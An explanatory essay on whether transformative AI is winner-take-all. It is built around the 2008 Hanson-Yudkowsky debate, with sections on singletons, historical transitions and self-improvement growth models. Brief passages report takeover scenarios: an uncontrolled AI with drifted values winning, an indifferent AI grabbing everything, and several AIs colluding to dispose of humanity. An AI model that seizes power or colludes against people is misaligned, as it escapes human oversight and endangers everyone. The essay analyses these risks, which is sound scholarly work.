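# Is transformative AI winner-take-all by default?

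## The claim that one actor wins without anyone's error

A winner-take-all technology is one that tends to leave a single actor able to rule all the others. In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence belongs in that class. They did so in public, in posts and comments on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is their slang for an AI that improves itself very suddenly.)

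The dispute over winners grew out of a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, in which several states race to run human minds on computers and one succeeds a day before the others. If the hardware can run those minds at ten thousand times human speed, that one-day lead amounts to about 27 years of work. The leading state could publish what it knows and let the others catch up, but it would have to trust that none of them was withholding a technique of its own.

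Hanson answered on 29 November with a post called "Total Tech Wars". Every new technology helps some people more than others, he wrote, so anyone can describe any technology as a war. People who see it that way will refuse to share, tolerate little dissent at home and race to be first. Hanson accepted that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in copying minds when computers had become far cheaper than human workers. But he argued that in a society with peace and property rights, winners seldom hurt others much by spending what they have won, and that governments have often wasted money on technology races whose prize they overrated. He also worried that careless talk of such a war could help start one.

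Yudkowsky made this claim in a comment replying to the post. As best he could tell, the landscape of these technologies, which disrupt the world far more than farming or the Internet did, is "without special effort winner-take-all". No one has to make a mistake for that situation to arise. "Getting out of it would imply special difficulty, not getting into it," he wrote, and he was not sure that anyone could get out. He offered this as the position he would try to support and had not yet made the full case for it.

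### What the terms mean

Neither man spoke of "transformative AI" in 2008. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a technology can meet in any of three ways. The first is AI that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that drives such a transition. The second is AI that can do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or the jobs that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to hire people. The third is AI surveillance, autonomous weapons or similar technology that drives the transition directly.

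Calling AI "transformative" sets a high bar, since its effects must be "comparable to the industrial revolution." Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, wrote that most newcomers took the phrase to mean something smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any that came with the Black Death or the two world wars. But the bar is vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what the comparison would mean in practice. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) still uses Karnofsky's wording and adds that no such transition has happened yet.

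This definition doesn't depend on who gains. It is also much broader than what Yudkowsky had in mind, which was an AI able to redesign itself well past human ability. If AI did most jobs and a dozen companies sold it at falling prices, it would have transformed the world without anyone ruling it. So the claim could be true of self-improving superintelligence and false of transformative AI in general.

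The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can stop any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans, and even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, though the last stretches the word "agency" a good deal. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. A decisive lead in AI was only one of the routes he listed. People might also build a singleton slowly, by agreement, to end arms races and solve other problems that separate states can't. He worried that a singleton would make everything depend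 on one world order. When a state goes bad, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it or step in, but a singleton has no neighbours to do this or to take people in.

The term for the lead itself is "decisive strategic advantage", from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How much is sufficient depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that very advanced AI could plausibly dominate countries that have only current systems and still fail against a competitor slightly behind.

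On 30 November, in a post called "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky used Bostrom's word to say what he meant by a winner-take-all technology: one with which, other things equal, some local actor tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. The important word is "option". Suppose a laboratory wakes up on Tuesday able to disable every army on Earth, and on Wednesday publishes everything it knows. It had a decisive strategic advantage for a day, there was never a singleton, and the technology was winner-take-all throughout. Yudkowsky insisted that the option is a fact about the technology and implies neither combat nor cruelty. Some possible agents would take it and then leave people alone. (An AI indifferent to people was another matter; he expected it to grab everything, since it would be choosing between a payoff of 10 and one of 1,000.)

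The definition was partly a response to Hanson. The day before, he had commented under "Total Tech Wars" that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or starves you. The definition avoids this objection because it leaves open what the winner will do. But Hanson's point still partly applies to how everyone else will react, because people who learn that a rival is about to have such an option will not wait to find out how kind the rival is.

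Hanson also wanted Yudkowsky to place AI on a continuum with familiar technologies by asking how unequal the outcomes tend to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also treats the matter as one of degree. Its race model represents the winner's advantage as a number from 0, where coming first brings no extra benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all. Yudkowsky's claim corresponds to a value at or very near 1.

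### Smooth, steep and cliff

In a second comment on "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky sorted technologies by how much difference sharing makes. In the easiest case, which he called smooth, no single actor comes to dominate even if nobody shares anything. Suppose twenty countries make batteries, and one of them is a year ahead and keeps its designs secret. A better battery does little to help anyone invent the next one, so the other countries stay a year behind. Secrecy helps the leader get rich selling batteries, but it doesn't help it pull further ahead.

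In a steep landscape, one actor pulls ahead and dominates unless the participants share their work. Suppose the twenty countries make machine tools instead, and the main thing anyone needs to make better tools is good tools. If all of them work in secret, the best-equipped country improves fastest. If its tools double in power every year while the runner-up's improve by 50%, and the two start almost level, the leader's tools are about 18 times as powerful after ten years. If all twenty publish, each country builds on the others' work, so the leader supplies only a small part of the progress and can't pull far ahead.

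If progress jumps suddenly, sharing knowledge is not enough to stop one country from pulling ahead. Suppose twenty countries publish everything they know up to Monday. On Tuesday, one of them finds a way to get a decade of design work out of its machines in a week. By the following Tuesday, it is far ahead of its rivals, who have only the knowledge shared on Monday. It may still choose to publish, but the earlier sharing does not force it to. Yudkowsky also allowed for a less dramatic version, in which one participant leaves the sharing pact, keeps reading what the others publish and adds private work of its own.

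He thought nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, was probably steep, and he had explained why in the post that provoked Hanson. By one calculation he cited, self-copying factories could spread across the Earth in two days, but even an owner with a week's lead would still need weapons, or some other means of governing, and those take design work of their own. Self-copying also comes in degrees. A device may make 50% of itself, or 90%, and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. With twenty-five countries racing and sharing some of their results, no country would suddenly have the technology while the rest had nothing.

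He argued that AI naturally lies on the cliff. Apart from self-improvement, he expected larger gaps between AI projects, because single insights would matter more, and less trade between them, because systems with different designs would have little to exchange. These were guesses he made in 2008 about how people would build AI.

Which landscape AI has matters because the two halves of his original comment assume different ones. If it is merely steep, a single winner is already the default wherever rivals keep their work to themselves, and the "special effort" that avoids it is sharing. His doubt about whether anyone could get out at all depends on the landscape being a cliff. A reader can accept the weaker half and reject the stronger one, and then the practical question is how much AI developers actually share or leak.

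### A winner with obedient machines

When Yudkowsky denied that an error was needed, he meant first the one Hanson had described, in which people talk themselves into a technology war. But his claim also covers a case where every developer is competent, every AI does exactly what its owner asks, and nobody wants a fight. Even then, he claims, one owner ends up able to dominate the rest. This fear differs from the fear that AI will escape human control, though the two are easy to confuse because the same people often hold both.

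Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, distinguish the view that one actor wins from the view that humans lose control of AI. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and they assume that its operators will keep the AI under control. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect about the same speed of progress but think that the operators will lose control. A third, looser group expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without giving anyone a weapon that overturns the existing order. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the same distinction when they list three dangers of a race between the United States and China: the rival wins, the race sets off a war, or humanity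 loses control of AI. They quote President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which makes sense only if the winner can control its AI.

Yudkowsky's own forecast combined the fear that one project wins with the fear that humans lose control of AI. He thought that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an AI whose values had drifted from anything they intended, so the most likely winner was an AI that nobody controlled. Still, either outcome could happen without the other. He also described a scenario in which several uncontrolled AIs develop at the same pace, make a deal with each other and dispose of humanity together. Humans would then lose control without one project beating the others, although the deal might count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

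Making AI obedient does not make it any less winner-take-all, because machines that are easier to control are more useful to someone who wants to rule. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts in the 2008 debate, made this argument about copied human minds. Hanson expected biological humans to keep their wealth in a world full of such minds. For that to happen, the copies must be controllable. Shulman argued that an owner with that much control could also use the copies to create a global singleton by force.

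### The argument in steps

To get from a small lead to a single ruler, the argument needs all of the following:

1. A lead grows. The actor in front improves faster than those behind.
2. The lead does not leak away. Rivals fail to close the gap by reading publications, copying, stealing, hiring the leader's staff or making the same discoveries themselves (all of which goes by the name of diffusion).
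3. The lead converts into power. Better AI gives its owner economic or military means that rivals cannot match.
4. The holder uses that power to put itself on top.
5. No agreement prevents this, whether by treaty, by monitoring or by some arrangement for sharing control.

Growth, secrecy and conversion are enough to make a technology winner-take-all as Yudkowsky defined it, because together they give one actor the option of forming a singleton. A singleton actually forms only if that actor chooses to form one and agreements fail to prevent it, and "Singletons Rule OK" left both questions open. Yudkowsky mentioned binding agreements, enforced by inspecting an AI's source code or by continuous monitoring, as possible patches that he had not yet discussed. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the option at about 51% and the singleton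 at about 33%.

The steps are not independent, since most of them depend on how fast a lead grows. A lead can be measured as lead time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, or as a capability ratio, which is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. If a follower is always six months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, even though the follower is still six months behind. This is why Bostrom, in Grace's summary, thinks that a project that starts its own rapid rise just after the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. He found that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Fast growth also leaves rivals less time to steal anything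 and governments less time to negotiate.

Sceptics dispute different steps of the argument, and it fails if any one of their objections holds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead can stay private, because with current security no company can prevent a determined state from stealing its models. They also expect a country that sees itself falling behind to consider sabotage or even missile strikes, which would stop the lead from growing. The political scientist James Fearon disputes that a lead can be turned into power. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

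### Hanson's demand

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more of the theory than their heated exchange suggests. Two weeks before "Total Tech Wars", Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field finishes ahead of the others. The lead is larger if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It is smaller if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, but the two disagreed about how strongly the factors would apply to AI.

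Hanson put the burden of proof on the claim that AI is special. Any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it as a war. He told Yudkowsky that to show AI is far more winner-take-all than anything humans have seen before, "you need a damn good additional argument". He granted that there might be one in the shape of the landscape, but he had not seen it yet. A day later he said he found it hardest to believe that an AI would grow so quickly, doubling in an hour for example, that its whole rise would be over well within the usual lead of one team over the next and before anyone could react. Yudkowsky wrote in December that a rise lasting two years would support the argument just as well. Slower growth is easier to believe, but it makes the scenario less frightening, since two years is long enough for rivals to steal, copy or retaliate.

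Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, estimated how much more productive a team would have to become to outcompete everyone else. New technologies usually spread, he wrote, and a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the edge outweighs its smaller size. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. A project that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump, so the required jump shrinks as AI projects grow. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

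## Who gained from farming, industry and the Internet

Whether AI would be an exception depends on how earlier upheavals turned out. Yudkowsky's comment mentioned two, farming and the Internet, and predicted that AI would both disrupt the world far more and be winner-take-all. Together, these predictions naturally suggest that bigger disruptions leave fewer winners, but Hanson had reviewed the history five months earlier and come close to the opposite conclusion.

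### Hanson's growth modes

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson describes economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, which he calls growth modes, separated by rare, sudden jumps, which he calls singularities. Two million years ago, our ancestors numbered about 10,000. By the time farming began, they numbered about 4 million, so the population doubled roughly every 250,000 years if growth was steady. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. The jump to farming took a few thousand years and the jump to industry took a few centuries, both much less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

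Almost no invention does this. Hanson looked at world output from 1950 to 2003 and found no acceleration that he could credit to any particular technology, although computers spread through the economy in those years. On his scale the Internet doesn't belong beside farming at all. Machines that think as well as people might, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. If such machines sped up growth by 60 to 250 times again, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is faster than those figures imply.)

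In June 2008 he asked how much the first people to adopt each mode had gained over everyone else, a gap he called transition inequality. He measured it mainly in descendants. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he noted that our ancestors seem to have gone through bottlenecks in which a few thousand individuals at most gave rise to everyone alive today. With farming, he estimated, the invading farmers supplied only 20-50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, because the locals picked up the new methods in time to survive. With industry the advantage looked smaller still. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from them. So starting the industrial revolution had multiplied their share of humanity by less than 2.5, he concluded. (Half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8, but nothing hangs on it.)

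A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three reasons for the decline. First, leads lasted for fewer generations. If a lead lasted for one doubling and a generation took 25 years, early humans had about 10,000 generations to outbreed their neighbours, farmers had 36, and industrial people had less than one. Second, people had become better at passing on what they knew, so a method could spread without its inventors' children spreading too. Third, he thought groups find it harder to displace each other when they depend on each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders. He therefore expected moderate inequality from the next jump, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

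The argument from generations could easily support the opposite conclusion for AI. If the economy doubled every month and a program could copy itself in an hour, about 700 generations would fit into one doubling. Hanson said that this reason was sensitive to generation times, and he put more trust in the other two. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he predicted that the next transition would produce large gaps between places, and thought that prosperous, well-balanced economies with flexible laws would do best. He thought that inventing the technology would help a place less than people in technology assume.

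The number of descendants is also an odd measure of winning, because a country with 1% of the world's people could rule the world. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europeans had gained more in output than in offspring, and a reader commented under his post that what matters is inequality of power.

### Farmers replaced most of Europe's foragers

Even by Hanson's own measure, his estimate for European farming now looks far too low. Earlier work on ancient DNA put the share of ancestry from incoming farmers above 75% across all of Europe after farming arrived, and *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) puts it at about 80%. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated the ancestry of 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago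 and compared the results with simulations in which farmers and foragers move, compete, have children and learn from each other. To reproduce this pattern of ancestry, they had to assume that the two groups almost never mated with each other and that very few foragers took up farming. At the front of the expansion, only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year.

The farmers, who came from what is now Turkey, advanced at about one kilometre a year. Their land fed far more people than the foragers' land did, so they did not need to conquer anyone. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) uses 67 ancient genomes to infer that the farmers' breeding population was about five times that of the foragers. It finds little sign of strong competition between the two groups, who lived alongside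 each other for more than 3,000 years between the Balkans and Denmark.

In the simulations by LaPolice and colleagues, raising the yearly learning rate from 0.1% to above 0.3% pushed farmer ancestry below half across most of Europe, although farming spread at nearly the same speed. Something like this seems to have happened around the Baltic, where farming arrived gradually with few or no incoming farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*. Forager ancestry also partly recovered elsewhere. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* (2025) describes one community in Germany, about 5,300 years ago, whose members had 34-58% forager ancestry.

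Outside Europe, the same farmers' head start mattered much less. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies feed themselves, counts at least eleven regions of the world where people domesticated plants or animals independently. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns* counts as many as 19, with starting dates between 12,000 and 4,000 years ago. A lead of several thousand years did not stop latecomers from inventing farming, because the first farmers had no way to reach them.

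In Europe, the winner from farming was a population that nobody commanded, and the first farming kings appeared much later. Bowles and Fochesato (2024) found in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* that large differences in wealth were rare and short-lived in western Eurasia until at least four thousand years after farming began.

### Britain got an empire but not the world

Britain had a decades-long head start in industry. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. The government banned the export of textile machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, memorized the designs and sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Later inventions spread faster. Britain opened its first intercity steam railway in 1830, and Belgium and Germany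 had steam railways by 1835. Britain's lead in output per person lasted much longer, until the United States overtook it around 1900.

But Britain never accounted for a very large part of the world economy. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its share of world output peaked at about 9% around 1870, when China, though much poorer per person, still produced nearly twice as much. Britain's share of the world's land was much larger, with its empire covering almost a quarter of it around 1920. The historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States.

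One reason Britain didn't conquer the rest of the world is that its advantage grew slowly. A country that grows one percentage point a year faster than its rivals for fifty years pulls ahead by a factor of about 1.6, which is a useful lead but not enough to conquer all of them together. If Britain had been thirty years ahead in everything, a lead that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has considered for this era, the outcome might have been different. But its techniques leaked within twenty years, and then Britain began to sell them. It let skilled workers leave from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, and its engineers and investors profited from building other countries' railways. By the time European states divided up Africa in the 1880s, several of them had steamships and modern rifles, and each could stop the others from taking everything.

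So the winners were a small group of states, which mostly conquered places without industry. The number of winners made little difference to the losers. Belgium had rivals, for example, but that did not make people in the Congo any freer. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers the cultural devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous societies the closest precedent for the harm that AI-driven growth could do.

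### The Internet's winners were firms

The people with the longest lead in the technology behind the web gained almost nothing from it. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to use his team's tools to build better tools, then use those to build still better ones, which is why his story comes up at the start of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson explained this by arguing that a tool becomes useful through thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

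The firms that did come to dominate entered their markets after competitors. AltaVista launched its search engine in 1995, three years before Google was founded, and Friendster and MySpace both had users before Facebook began in 2004. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search, with about 90% of American queries. Facebook passed 3 billion monthly users, but in November 2025 another federal judge ruled that its owner, Meta, had no monopoly in social networking because it faced so much competition from TikTok and YouTube.

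Concentration like this fits Hanson's view of history better than it might seem. In *The Future of Inequality*, written three and a half years after his posts on transitions, he argued that moving first has come to matter less, while inequality within each era has grown. Larger nations, cities and firms have become workable, he argued, so the biggest have pulled away from the rest. He cited data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, in which a few firms held most of the market for most products, but none had more than 75% of any market, which is less than Google's share of search.

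Still, market share did not give these firms power over states. China has blocked Facebook since 2009. When the social network X defied a Brazilian court in 2024, the court blocked it nationwide, and X gave in within six weeks. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Australia, where Facebook removed all news from its site for several days in February 2021 and won a real but limited concession when the government softened a bill the company disliked.

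The three cases look like this side by side:

| | Farming | Industry | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won | A people | A group of states | A few firms |
| Size: doubling time of the economy | From 250,000 years to 900 | From 900 years to 15 | No visible change by 2003 |
| Speed | A few thousand years | A few centuries | A few decades |
| Lead time | Up to 8,000 years between independent starts | About 20 years in cotton spinning | None; Google and Facebook started late |
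| Concentration | 75-80% of ancestry in Europe; at least 11 separate origins worldwide | Britain: 9% of output, almost a quarter of land with its empire | Google: 90% of US searches |

Larger transitions did not consistently produce fewer winners. Concentration roughly followed size when measured by the displacement of people, with farming, the largest transition, producing the most concentrated result and the Internet, the smallest, the least. The order is reversed for market share, and the closest anyone came to ruling the world was with industry. The later transitions also took place in a better-connected world, so even where a pattern appears, three cases can't separate the effect of size from the effect of connection.

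### Yudkowsky's precedents

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had the wrong list and farming set too low a standard. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he doubted that a hundred times as many people had done a hundred times as much useful thinking. He thought farming mattered because settled life led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing. Farming also fed specialists who could spend their lives on one subject.

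He proposed two other precedents, the origin of life and the human mind. Some molecule, or cycle of molecules, began to copy itself, and every living thing today descends from it. Some copies contained errors, and a few errors improved the copying, which began a search for better designs in a world that had no other. He wrote that the question of sharing improvements with rivals could not come up because "there were no partners from outside".

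Yudkowsky made the case for human minds in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two imaginary observers who watch early humans begin to talk. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to keep up because they share 95% of their genes with humans and so should be 95% as good at exchanging ideas. The sceptic adds that even a partner who is worse at everything can be worth trading with. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth. Yudkowsky accepted that this was only an analogy, but he wanted readers to notice that what actually happened would have sounded absurd beforehand.

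Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. Humans imitate each other, which has limited what anyone gains by having an idea first. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the others. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded improvements, a human could not install a better cortex. That may well be true, and it explains how AIs in general could leave humanity behind, but Hanson had asked why one AI should beat the rest.

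Both precedents have the same weakness, which is that a new kind of thing displaced an old kind and then split into rivals. Yudkowsky himself remarked that hardly any copies of the first replicator are left, and that evolution was what really took over. The replicator's descendants have preyed on each other ever since. Humans pushed aside the other apes and have never had a single ruler. In the debate, Yudkowsky listed such splitting among the things that make a single winner less likely. An AI whose copies all kept the same goals might avoid splitting, but neither life nor humanity is a precedent for that.

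In all these cases, whether outsiders could copy the winner predicts the outcome better than size does. The first replicator had no outsiders to copy it, and chimpanzees couldn't copy humans. European foragers could have learned to farm but seldom did, and farmers largely replaced them. The exception was around the Baltic, where foragers did learn and stayed. Americans and Belgians copied British industry within a generation and became rivals.

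### How much so few cases can show

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to predicting the future from a trend at all. He thought that past records are a good guide to problems with similar causes to earlier ones, but fail when the causes change. Moore's law, the steady doubling of what a computer chip can do, depended on engineers thinking at human speed, so he saw no reason for the doubling to keep its old pace once minds a million times faster took over the work. He drew only the loose conclusion that progress should speed up.

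Hanson answered that all reasoning leaves out some details, and that the purpose determines which ones, just as a hammer's weight matters for carrying it but its colour matters for displaying it on a wall. For a system that suddenly grows faster because its knowledge feeds back into its growth, he preferred the concepts of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, to ones Yudkowsky had devised himself. Yudkowsky replied that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

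Hanson has the better method, since other people can check his concepts against data, but there isn't much data. In *Testing My Growth Model* he conceded that the figures for the forager and early farming eras are poor. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two versions of his model to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. They fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. Yet one version has industry doubling output every 15 years and needs an extra mode, starting around 1730, that Hanson found hard to interpret. The other has industry doubling output every 6.3 years and becoming the larger part of the economy only in 2020. For the next mode, the first version allows doubling times from under three weeks to four years, while the second gives about two weeks.

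Economic growth may not have come in separate modes. An essay for Open Philanthropy describes the same history as growth that keeps accelerating as the economy gets larger, which makes it unstable and liable to end in either explosion or collapse. When Hanson tried a smooth curve of this type, it fitted much worse than separate modes, with an average error of 10%, and reached infinity in 2004. But a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* complained that people on all sides, including Hanson, had rarely tested systematically how well their curves fit.

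The evidence for a decline in transition inequality is even weaker. Inequality does fall from humans to farmers to industrial Europeans, but any three cases would appear in descending order by chance one time in six, and Hanson chose the measure after seeing the cases. Adding another case, such as the four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons, might also change the trend.

When Yudkowsky pressed him, Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as it had at between a quarter and a half. But he put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%. If that could happen only when the series breaks, he must have thought it less than 2-4% likely even after a break. That second estimate has to rest on an argument about how AI itself would grow, because history is no longer a guide once the series has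 broken.

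## How self-improving AI could widen a small lead

Hanson gave a single hand-written AI less than a 1% chance of suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Most of that difference comes from what each man expected of one feedback loop. An AI that can do some AI research helps people build a better AI, which does more of the research or does it faster, and that AI helps build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual tasks could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

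Hanson opened his exchange with Yudkowsky by imagining a company called UberTool, to argue that tools that improve tools are nothing new. UberTool has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving each other. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to come into the open only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Yudkowsky thought part of the answer was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs would build up an advantage faster than human teams with good tools.

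### Flat or explosive

An AI that improves AI changes the thing doing the improving, whereas a computer mouse helps an engineer work faster without changing the engineer's brain. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a loop of this kind has two likely outcomes. Either each improvement enables too little further improvement and progress soon dies away, or each enables more than enough and progress accelerates rapidly. An outcome in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he thought it unlikely that AI would "fly through the soft takeoff keyhole" (quoted in the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*). On this view, an AI project could spend years below the threshold for self-sustaining improvement with little to show for it, then cross the threshold and leave everyone behind. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted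 in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate.

In *Hard takeoff*, the post containing the keyhole remark, Yudkowsky also wrote that no mathematics could predict the path of such a rise, because real life would be full of jumps, bottlenecks and lucky finds. A commenter reasonably asked how he could then know that the keyhole was narrow. It is narrow for some equations, but others leave a good deal of room between growth that dies away and growth that explodes.

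Hanson mainly doubted that an AI could improve fast enough to finish before the next team arrived. Whether it could depends on how far ahead the leader would be of a rival following the same growth curve a few months behind.

### A follower three months behind

The philosopher Toby Ord works through the mathematics of such loops in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Researchers usually start from this equation:

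dA/dt = kA^p

In a simple model, an AI's capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^p, where k sets the overall pace and p determines how much progress speeds up as the AI improves. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^p. If a second developer follows exactly the same curve three months behind, the time gap always stays at three months, so any change in the lead must be in the ratio of their capabilities.

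If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With p = 1/2, for example, capability grows with the square of time. A year after starting from almost nothing, the leader is (12/9)², or about 1.8, times as capable as a follower that started three months later. After ten years, it is only about 1.05 times as capable.

If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. Faster growth makes that ratio larger for a given lead. A three-month lead makes the leader 1.41 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

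If p is above 1, A grows without bound as it approaches a fixed date. With p = 2, capability is proportional to one divided by the time left before that date, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + lag/(time left). With a three-month lag, the ratio is 1.25 with twelve months left, 2 with three months left, 4 with one month left and about 14 with a week left. It reaches 100 only in the last day. Christiano thought a $100 billion project would need a productivity jump of that size to outcompete everyone else.

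Under this equation, a fixed lead in time makes the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keep growing only if p is above 1. But the ratio can be large even when p isn't above 1. For example, a follower is proportionally further behind under steady monthly doubling than it is a month before the limit of the p = 2 curve.

The equation leaves out most of what a real race involves, including copying by the follower and differences in chips and staff. Real capabilities also can't become infinite, so both developers eventually reach a ceiling. If it is the same ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader and the ratio falls back to 1. Even an explosion may therefore give the leader only a temporary advantage, and what it does with those months matters more than how high its capabilities climb.

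The measured size of a lead also depends on the units chosen for A. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If two programs improve while staying 100 Elo points apart, the better one continues to score about 64% against the other, yet the ratio of their ratings shrinks towards 1. Such a ratio is meaningful only if multiples of A are meaningful. For this reason, much of the research on p measures A as the amount of research labour that a fixed set of chips can supply, so "four times as capable" means four times as many AI researchers at work.

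### Does software research pay for itself?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out whether automating AI research would make AI progress accelerate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI could already do every task in AI research and that the number of chips stayed fixed, so all further progress had to come from better software.

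Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows even as the number of researchers grows. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and the total time approaches eight months however many doublings follow. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the explosive case the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

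Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes faster than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Ignoring the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, r converts into the exponent as p = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 gives a p of 1.5. The p = 2 curve is an extreme case because it assumes that research never gets harder.

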